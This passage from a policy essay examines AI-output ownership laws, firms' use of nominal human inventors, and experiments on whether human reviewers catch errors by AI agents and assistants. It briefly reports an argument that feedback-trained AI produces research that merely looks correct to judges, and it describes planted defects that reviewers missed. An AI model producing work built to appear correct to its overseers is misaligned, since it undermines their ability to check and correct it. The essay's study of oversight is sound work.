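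### Ukraine's separate right

Ukraine has gone further than the UK by creating a right specifically for machine output. Since 1 January 2023, its copyright law has reserved authorship for natural persons but added a sui generis right for what it calls non-original objects generated by a computer program. Such an object must differ from existing similar objects, and the program must have produced it without a person's direct participation, according to The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024). This avoids the British contradiction, because nobody has to show that a machine's work is original in the human sense.

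Ukraine's right lasts 25 years, counted from the start of the year after the object's creation (Petosevic's *Ukraine Adopts New Copyright Law*). By the same calculation as before, that is worth about 82% of permanent protection. A user who makes a substantial creative contribution can still get ordinary copyright, which lasts longer. Creative prompting and editing may count as such contributions, according to a guide published by the legal directory Chambers. Ukraine thus keeps a modest reward for human involvement, but a company that wanted the longer term could try to present a casual prompt as a creative one.

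The right is also open to more owners than in Britain. AIPPI's *Sui Generis* explains that it can go not only to the person who started the process but also to the system's developer, a licensee or someone else with rights in the software. The theory of directed technical change implies that a developer has a stronger reason to build systems that work alone if it can own their output than if its customers own everything. The developer would also have to agree with its customers on who owns what, and the statute's long list of possible owners may make that harder.

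Ukraine's law has so far produced almost no evidence about incentives. The country's intellectual property office registered works containing AI-generated material under the new right in 2024, so there is some demand for it. But Ukraine had no landmark court decisions on AI and copyright as of a guide by Mamunya, Prokhorova and colleagues (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. The law also took effect less than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion, so any change in Ukrainian AI investment since then has much larger causes than a 25-year right in pictures.

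### South Africa's patent and China's rulings

South Africa is the exception on patents. In 2021 its patent office granted Thaler's application, which named DABUS as the inventor, while offices and courts in larger markets were turning him down. The South African office checks only that an applicant has completed the forms properly. Courts decide questions such as whether the invention is new, and only if someone challenges the patent. So the grant was not a considered decision that machines can invent. An investor could not safely assume that a South African court would uphold such a patent, and a rival could still copy the invention in every country where Thaler had failed.

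Chinese courts, by contrast, have made considered decisions, but about works that people directed. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, the plaintiff posted online an image he had made with a generative AI tool, and the defendant reposted it without permission. The court found infringement because the plaintiff had determined certain details of the image through his prompts. The UK government describes a second case, in which two businesses used an AI-generated image that the plaintiff had edited with other software. Both had to compensate him.

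These rulings give prompts more weight than the U.S. Copyright Office does. They reward the person who steers the tool, much as Mukherjee and Chang propose, and a company whose system produced images on a standing instruction could not confidently rely on them. Still, whether the law treats a picture as having a human author may matter little in everyday use. The person who typed the prompt owns the picture in China as its author, and would probably also own it in the UK under the rule for works without a human author.

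### The EU database right

The EU's database right provides the best evidence on rewarding investment without authorship. Since the late 1990s, EU countries have protected database makers who invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, even when the result involves no creativity. The right lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from extracting a substantial part of the database. The EU created it to encourage its database industry, which was smaller than the American one.

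Unlike Ukraine's right or section 9(3), the EU's database right covered a large market, and companies litigated over it. The European Commission evaluated it in 2005 and found its effect on database production unproven. The number of European databases listed in an industry directory was about the same in 2004 as in 1998, when the right was new. North American producers, who had no such right, meanwhile increased their share of the market. European publishers nevertheless told the Commission they wanted to keep the right. A second evaluation, in 2018, again found no proven effect on database production or on the industry's competitiveness.

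A comparison like this can't show how much Europe would have produced without the right. The dot-com crash fell within the period, and American firms had a larger home market in a single language. The Court of Justice also narrowed the right in 2004 by ruling that money spent creating data, rather than collecting them, doesn't count toward protection. Still, two evaluations 13 years apart found no benefit in a large economy, which fits the weak response to Japan's broader patents.

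In *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right*, Mayidanyk compared a draft of Ukraine's law with the EU database right and treated the protection of substantial investment as the only possible justification for a right in AI output. The draft did not make clear how much investment was enough. Under a high threshold, most machine-made pictures would not qualify because they cost almost nothing to make, but a molecule that a robotic laboratory found after months of experiments might. The EU has since moved towards less protection for machine output. Its Data Act of 2023 excludes data generated by connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, from the database right.

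### How much the test can show

For decades, Section 9(3) has provided for ownership of machine-made works, but the investment it was meant to encourage went mainly elsewhere. So an output right is not enough by itself to draw AI development to a country. The UK government suggests that incentives to develop AI may even be unrelated to such rights, since the United States and China attract more AI investment than the UK without a comparable provision.

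That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reward from copyright depends more on where a work is sold than on where it is made. International agreements generally oblige countries to protect one another's works, so a developer in California could hope to benefit from British protection on its British sales without moving to London. Section 9(3) gives a London developer no protection in America. Even if output rights were a powerful incentive worldwide, AI companies would have little reason to gather in the countries that grant them.

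The effect of a right also depends on the size of the market it covers. Suppose a company that makes pictures has the same numbers as the drug company in the earlier example. Its machine-made pictures are worth 70 without exclusive rights and 100 with them, and it switches to the autonomous route if the value rises above 86. If 5% of its sales are in the UK, a perfectly reliable British right would raise the value only to 71.5, and the company would keep its artists. The right would have to cover more than 53% of its sales to make the company switch. An American or Chinese right could come much closer to that share, and nobody could predict its effect from the British record.

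The test is also limited by timing. For most of the period since 1988, no AI system could write a publishable article or paint a saleable picture from a short instruction, so section 9(3) had little to reward. Once systems could do so, companies adopted them even where ownership was doubtful. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, cites Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and notes that the widespread belief that nobody owns such work rests largely on American cases. Evidently software companies don't need a clear right before they automate. A drug company might need one, because it must publish its molecule and pay for trials. But apart from South Africa's unexamined patent, none of these legal protections covers inventions.

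If Britain repeals section 9(3), researchers could get a cleaner comparison than was possible while it was in force. Machine-generated text and pictures would lose their protection, while recordings and films from similar systems would keep theirs. Researchers could then track how many people companies employ to work on each group, and how carefully those people check the output. The difference might be too small to detect if as few companies rely on the provision as the consultation suggests.

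## How firms behave when a rule requires a human

The effect of an output right would depend largely on k, the cost of a nominal human in the earlier model. Nobody has measured k directly, but patent practice, copyright registration and two rules outside intellectual property give some idea of its size.

### What patent lawyers tell companies to do

Since the USPTO's 2025 guidance made human conception the only test of inventorship, law firms have been turning the guidance into instructions for research staff. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends that before inventors run an AI tool, they write down how they frame the problem and what design choices they have made. It also recommends that they then record, with timestamps, why they chose or changed a particular output. The firm also tells companies to forbid patent filings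 on anything an AI system conceived.

According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody advises companies to make sure that at least one person conceived the subject of every claim. If nobody qualifies, the company can have people improve the invention until somebody does, or keep it as a trade secret. Staff should be careful with public AI tools in either case, because using them can compromise secrecy and leaves records that an opponent can demand in court.

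Lawyers disagree about how much the person must do. Barnes & Thornburg's *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal* warns that prompting and repeated selection are not enough, and that the records must show that the inventor held a definite idea of the complete invention. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) gives selection more weight, arguing that an engineer who can explain why one candidate works and the others don't has in substance described the invention, while one who can't has probably contributed too little. It therefore advises companies to keep rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them, which they usually throw away. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Revised 2025 Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* raises the possibility that a person could qualify as an inventor just by describing the AI system's output in detail, even if critical parts of the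 idea were not hers.

On that last reading, a chemist could become the inventor of a machine's molecule by spending an afternoon writing. IPWatchdog's reading would require her to do the substantial work of understanding the molecule well enough to compare it with the alternatives. That requirement is the best reason to think the rule keeps people involved, since a chemist who can explain why 199 structures were worse must at least have looked at them.

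However, lawyers' advice doesn't show what companies do. Quinn (2026) observes in *When AI Adoption Outpaces IP Protection* that many companies are adopting AI faster than their intellectual property reviews can handle.

### Why patent offices seldom notice

The USPTO already presumed that applicants name the true inventors before it issued its 2025 guidance. In FAQs on the 2024 version, quoted in Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Publishes FAQs on Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, the agency said that examiners typically don't ask about inventorship. They may now be even less demanding. Rich and Borella (2025) report on the blog Patent Docs that the agency's new leadership wants examiners to read the same case law more flexibly and in favour of granting patents.

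Other countries don't check more closely either. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, point out that most don't require applicants to explain how they made an invention. The European Patent Office checks that the named inventor is human, but not that the person invented anything. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed an applicant to name a person as inventor of something DABUS had produced. The court required a human contribution that significantly influenced the result, but reasoned that no AI system works entirely without human input. Kim, cited in the article, objects that this makes "any human" sufficient.

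The usual safeguard against false inventorship is also missing, because an AI system can't sue for credit or a share of the rights, as a chemist could if her company left her name off a patent. Competitors are therefore the most likely to expose a nominal inventor, and they have reason to look only when a patent blocks something they want to do.

### The risk in court

*Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026) shows how serious a mistake in naming inventors can be. Fortress, which sells fences and railings, sued a competitor over two patents on pre-assembled cable railing panels. Fortress's owner and an employee had developed the panels with help from Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, two men at a Chinese quality-control company who suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables. The patents named only the owner and employee as inventors.

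During the lawsuit Fortress conceded that Lin and Huang were joint inventors. It found Lin and added his name, but Huang had left his job years earlier without a forwarding address. A court can correct the list of inventors only after notifying everyone concerned, and nobody could notify Huang. The Federal Circuit therefore held both patents invalid.

The case did not involve AI, but lawyers soon saw a connection. Fortress might have found its missing inventor, but no company can add an AI system to a patent as an inventor. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* concludes that patents would be invalid if courts accepted AI systems as joint inventors. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* gives a similar warning about drug research. But courts may follow the USPTO and treat an AI system as an instrument. No inventor would then be missing, and the patent would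 fail only if no human had conceived the invention.

Fortress found Huang only after the ruling. In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), its lawyers said they had asked the USPTO to add him. They also objected that the decision lets any joint inventor, even one who has signed away all rights, destroy a patent by refusing to be named, and that an inventor who moved to a competitor might want to do so. A company with a nominal inventor has a similar weakness, because any employee who knows how the work was really done could later testify against it.

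The burden of proof favours the patent owner, because a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence that the named inventor did not conceive the invention. IPWatchdog notes that records too thin to show who conceived it also can't rule out the named inventor. A company whose named inventor did not conceive the invention may therefore be safer keeping few records than honest ones, though its lawyers recommend the opposite.

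But thin records cause trouble when a company licenses an invention. A drug company buying a licence will ask who invented the molecule, and it can't learn that from the legal presumption. *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) proposes that valuations of AI-assisted inventions include a discount for this uncertainty. If buyers applied one, companies that named nominal human inventors would receive less for their inventions long before any trial.

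### Many warnings and no count

No study appears to have measured how many patents name a person who contributed little, so the available sources are only warnings. A paper from C-IP2, an intellectual property centre at George Mason University, cautions that AI output can look as if a human invented it and that applicants may not disclose the AI system's role. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Are Shields Protecting Inventions From AI Misuse* (2026) tells patent lawyers to expect clients to use AI to generate descriptions of their inventions. An AI-generated description doesn't show that AI conceived the invention, because a chemist can ask a chatbot to write up an idea that was entirely hers.

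The closest thing to direct evidence is Abbott's report that lawyers told some early users of inventive software to name themselves as the inventors. Court records don't help, because according to Shchetynin and colleagues, the only relevant cases so far are Thaler's, and he openly denied being the inventor.

*AI Is Inventing Molecules*, written by lawyers, predicts that the problem will lead to invalid patents and more secrecy. It proposes letting the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. Firms would then have no reason to name a nominal inventor, but the law would no longer require a real one either, so the change would amount to an output right.

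### A proposal to test the threshold

In May 2026, Shchetynin and his co-authors proposed using test cases to create the missing case law. A group of companies, universities and public bodies would prepare a series of inventions that were patentable in every other respect, with the human share of the work rising from 0 to 100%. They would file each one in several countries, disclose honestly what the people and the AI system had done, and appeal refusals. If patent offices are consistent, they will refuse every invention below some point in the series and accept every one above it. With shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, for example, two refusals followed by three grants would put the threshold between 25 and 50%. Another version would vary the technology and the way people use AI, which would give less precise answers but cover more kinds of research.

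In a trial run in August 2024, 23 intellectual property professionals, professors and AI experts judged six imaginary cases. In the first, a researcher gave ChatGPT a general request for a folding bicycle and took what it produced. 17% agreed that the researcher met the legal criteria for an inventor, and 69% disagreed. After the researcher asked for specific edits, 30% agreed and 35% disagreed. When a researcher chose the parameters for a simulation that improved an air-disinfection device, 65% agreed. In a case about using ChatGPT to improve an existing Apple patent on touchscreen gestures, 35% agreed before specific edits and 44% after.

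The rise from 17% to 30% represents only three people because there were so few respondents. Still, a few more prompts halved the opposition to the bicycle's inventor, which is weak evidence that a company could make a nominal human more convincing with very little effort.

A harder problem for the full experiment is that human contribution has no natural unit. If a chemist chooses the protein and an AI system designs the molecule, nobody can say whether her share is 20% or 60%. A clear threshold would reassure companies that keep people in the work, but others could use it to learn exactly how little a person needs to do. Because the participants would volunteer information that ordinary applicants leave out, the results would show what the law requires but not how often companies comply.

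### Copyright registration and its gaps

The U.S. Copyright Office, unlike the USPTO, asks applicants about AI. Its March 2023 guidance requires them to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to describe what the human author contributed. An applicant who knowingly conceals such material can lose the benefit of the registration, which the owner of an American work needs to sue for infringement.

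The Copyright Office depends largely on applicants' honesty. It had already registered *Zarya of the Dawn* when it learned from the artist's social media posts that Midjourney had made the pictures. It then replaced the registration with a narrower one covering her text and her arrangement of the images. Without those posts, the artist might still have the original registration.

A modest amount of real human work can also be enough to register a copyright. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture by the head of Invoke, a company that makes image software. He had repeatedly selected parts of an AI-generated image and had the system redraw them. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts, but not the parts themselves.

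Film studios have more reason to be careful, since their income depends on copyright. Disney planned to use AI to put Dwayne Johnson's face on a body double in some scenes of its live-action *Moana*, but none of that footage was to appear in the finished film. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Is It Still Disney Magic If It's AI?* (2025) that the studio feared it might not own every part of the film. Disney was also concerned about data security, so copyright may not have been the deciding reason. Few publishers or game companies have said publicly that they keep writers or artists to secure copyright, so it is hard to tell whether Disney's caution is typical.

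### Does the rule protect creative jobs?

The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025) that media companies dislike paying creative workers, but dislike it even more when others copy their products for free. He reasons that if nobody can own AI output, a company that wants a copyright has to pay people to make something.

That reasoning holds only for companies that need copyright and can't get it by hiring one editor. The spread of AI-written code suggests that software firms automate even when ownership is doubtful. An advertiser whose picture will be out of date in a month has little to fear from copying. A film studio needs copyright, but it could have a few people select, cut and arrange AI-generated footage, then claim copyright in the edited film. Rivals could copy individual shots, though not the whole film. The camera crew and animators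 might still lose their jobs, even though the editors would keep theirs.

A labour contract can protect jobs more directly. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the studios, a company that gives a writer an AI-generated draft can't use it to reduce her credit or pay. The company therefore saves nothing on her fee by hiring her only to tidy up the draft.

### Hiring software in New York City

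Researchers have observed firms' behaviour more closely under a rule about hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers who use such software must commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. But the rules apply only if the software's output is the only basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides people's conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several has no such duties. A company therefore avoids an expense by keeping a person in the process, rather than gaining a right as it does under patent law.

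*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no automated hiring software, or decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

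The audits that employers did publish had suspiciously good results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were higher. Employers with worse results may have concluded that they had no duty to publish.

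Some employers seem to have ignored the law. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases in the same group. The low numbers therefore don't show how many employers relied on a nominal human. An employer could probably do so safely, because an outsider would find it hard to prove that a company wasn't following its written policy that recruiters make the final decision.

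### Automated decisions in the European Union

EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Companies may make them only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. Here too, a company can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve the machine's recommendations.

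The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor credit score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. A credit agency therefore no longer falls outside the rule just because a bank clerk acts on its score.

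Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on Uber's decision to shut several drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role was hardly more than symbolic.

These judgments suggest that courts can recognise when a human's role is only nominal, provided a case reaches them. A driver who loses his work knows it and has good reason to sue, but naming a false inventor for an AI-designed molecule doesn't harm anyone as obviously. The rulings also don't show how many European companies have since given their reviewers real authority.

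### How strongly each rule binds

Firms seem to find it easiest to use a human in name only in New York, where employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies, and hardest under the EU rule, where courts examine how much the person influenced the result. In copyright, the difficulty depends on the work. One artist can easily hide how she made a picture, but hundreds of people work on a film and any of them might reveal how it was made. Studios have an easier option than lying, however, because a small amount of genuine editing gives them most of the protection they need.

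For an ordinary patent, a firm probably needs to do little more than write a plausible record, since few patents ever reach a court. A successful drug is the main exception, because makers of cheap copies have a strong reason to challenge its patent. In the earlier example, the company kept its chemists only if the chance of losing the patent exceeded 43%. If copying would cut the molecule's value to 40 instead of 70, a 22% chance would be enough.

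Even 22% looks high while challengers face a demanding standard of proof and have no successful AI case to follow. The threat of invalidation under the human-contribution rule therefore probably isn't enough on its own to keep many chemists at work. It may keep more at drug companies that can't tolerate doubt about their most valuable patents, which are also the companies where an output right would be most likely to change who does the research. One well-publicised judgment against an AI-made drug could make other companies take the rule as seriously.

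## Experiments on whether human oversight catches errors

Keeping chemists at work makes a laboratory safer only if they catch mistakes that would otherwise do harm. Few experiments have studied laboratories, but hundreds have compared how well people, AI systems, and people working with AI systems perform the same task.

### People, machines and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons in total. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

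The result depended mainly on whether people or the AI system did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the system did better, the combination did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). One team used the same set-up for three tasks, two of which show the contrast. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73% and the two together 90%. Removing the person would therefore have raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on the reviews and lowered it by 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the system.

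Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI system alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Pairs did better when the person and the system handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments may explain the difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes similar results in randomised medical trials from 2025 and 2026, in which AI improved doctors' work but doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI system alone.

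As AI systems outperform people at more tasks, human reviewers will more often lower the average score. This is weak evidence against the claim that removing people makes AI less safe, because average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. Suppose an AI system approves 1,000 molecules for synthesis and 10 of them are dangerous to make, so it is right 99% of the time. A reviewer stops five of the dangerous ones but also rejects 20 harmless ones. Accuracy falls to 97.5%, so by the measure used in most of these experiments her review made the results worse, even though it halved the number of dangerous syntheses.

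### Accepting bad advice

People often trust machines when they shouldn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Someone with this bias may follow a machine's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, each with 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice.

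The doctors still caught many of the errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, doctors were right about 62% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have done unaided.

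The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less accurate when an AI's suggestion was wrong. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

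A trial in lung pathology found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that adopting its error did harm in 12. Doctors may also defer less in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests the doctors weren't copying its assessments, though it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

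### Checking an agent's code

Software development is a closer parallel to an autonomous laboratory, because an agent does the work and a person decides whether to accept it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

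Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the program. In five of the 43 misses, their test exposed the defect but they misread the result. In another 23, they had made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, for instance, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero.

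When the automatic checks failed, people readily found the problem. These visible failures may also have made them more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern holds, supervisors of a more reliable agent will have fewer defects to catch but will be less likely to notice each one.

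AI can also help with checking, though it may direct attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers who received AI-written code reviews found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

### When oversight works

Oversight worked fairly well in an experiment on websites designed to manipulate their users. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people each do eight online tasks alone and watch a recording of Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing eight others. They could pause the recording or stop the task. When a website slipped an extra item into the shopping cart, 70% of people working alone avoided the trick, compared with 100% of those supervising the agent. For boxes ticked in advance, the figures were 33% and 80%. Across the 16 kinds of manipulation, supervision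 raised the avoidance rate for ten, left it at 100% for four and lowered it for two.

The supervisors had the authority to stop the agent and only a few tasks to watch. They often stopped it when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, even if they hadn't identified the trick. Similarly, a chemist could stop a robot that reached for the wrong bottle, even if she didn't yet know what it was about to make.

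Some of the credit belongs to the agent, which in earlier tests without a supervisor had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and paused to ask the user about the other five. On those five, supervisors avoided between 25% and 82% of the manipulations, and on four of the five they did better than people working alone. Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several participants ignored everything on the page except the product the agent had chosen.

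Time also seems to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that gap is the time it takes to repair code. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their errors appeared larger when they had to hurry.

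A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the doctor was right and the system was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source did.

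The study's assessment of oversight also depends on the standard of comparison. The published counts imply that doctors would have been right 87.5% of the time if they had always copied the system. Using their own judgement made them less accurate than that overall, but it also prevented 31 of the 48 errors that copying would have introduced into their correct answers.

Showing people more of what an agent did may not be enough to help them catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped 12 participants find errors faster, but it barely improved their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

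Even a reviewer who can spot a problem may have little reason to act on it. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals followed discriminatory AI advice as often as advice from a system designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A chemist whose employer wants the molecule quickly may face similar pressure.

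These conditions may become harder to meet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback teaches AI systems to produce research that looks correct to human judges, and that reviewers may have to check large amounts of it quickly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use invented checking tasks, so their results need to be compared with how users actually approve agents' actions.

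### Green's case against relying on a human check

Requiring human oversight could make matters worse if that oversight often fails. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. It argues that these policies assume people can reliably correct algorithms, that most evidence contradicts this assumption, and that the policies therefore give governments false confidence in systems they should improve or abandon.

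One of Green's examples is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, despite concerns about errors and bias, partly because judges could overrule it. Green replies that judges often overrule such software in harsher and racially biased ways. He also objects that human oversight shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to front-line staff with little power over it. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

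One reply is that a weak check is still better than none. The programmers who fixed 39% of the hidden defects left the code with fewer defects than if nobody had looked. A human overseer can also stop a system when something seems wrong, as the people watching the web agent did, and a person remains accountable for the result.

The reply works only if oversight doesn't encourage people to use the system much more. Suppose an unsupervised system would cause 100 accidents a year and an overseer prevents 39 of them. If her presence reassures the company enough to run twice as many projects, 122 accidents will occur each year. The total exceeds the original 100 once use grows by more than about 64%. Answerability has limits too. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that final approval alone does not establish meaningful responsibility, because the person may not understand the work well enough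 to judge it.

Green's objection applies only indirectly to the human-contribution rule. Patent offices don't present a named inventor as proof that a laboratory is safe, so the name alone should do little to falsely reassure regulators. That could change if governments defended the rule as a safety measure without checking what inventors supervise.

### Would the inventor notice the danger?

A chemist who conceived a molecule would have knowledge useful for overseeing its production. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, concludes that spotting subtle errors in AI output depends on expertise in the subject. The coding experiment fits this conclusion, though its groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%.

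But her patent doesn't require her to be there while the agent works, as in the earlier example of the laboratory left running over a weekend. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise it while it runs. For example, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI systems that carry out whole research projects and found several methodological failures that people could easily overlook. They recommend that journals ask for more than the finished paper.

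No experiment appears to have tested whether inventors make good overseers. The closest is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which separated planning from supervision. In the study, 248 people used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

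In one travel task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The outcome was correct for 6% of people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the agent's actions, 3% of those who could only edit the plan, 23% of those who could only correct the actions, and 22% of those who could do both. Being able to edit the plan did not protect people from the agent's mistakes in carrying it out, partly because those who could only edit the plan had no way to intervene later.

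A better measure of whether participants noticed problems is whether they trusted the result when it was right and distrusted it when it was wrong. Across the six tasks, all four groups did so about 65% of the time, so taking part in the planning apparently did not make people better judges of the outcome. But they were editing a machine's plan for an everyday errand, which requires much less understanding than conceiving a molecule, and the worst result was a bad booking.

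A direct test would put chemists in charge of a simulated robotic laboratory run by an AI agent. One group would design the molecule themselves, a second would choose one from the agent's list, and a third would only monitor safety. In some runs, the agent would swap in a reagent that produces a toxic gas, and the researchers would count how many chemists in each group stopped it in time. If the designers did no better than those who chose from the list, requiring a human to conceive the invention would add little safety beyond having any chemist present. If the safety group did much better than both, a direct duty to supervise would protect people more than any rule about who can be an inventor.

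## How fast AI autonomy has grown without these rights

If developers needed to own autonomous output before they would build autonomous systems, the refusals to grant such rights in 2025 and 2026 should have slowed them. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Thaler in March 2025, and the USPTO reaffirmed that November that a human must conceive an invention for it to be patented. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case, and the UK government proposed repealing section 9(3).

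Over the same period, AI systems became able to complete much longer tasks alone. When the D.C. Circuit ruled, the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

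### The length of task a model can complete

Both figures are "time horizons", a measure that METR introduced in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. Researchers can estimate it by fitting a curve such as

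P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

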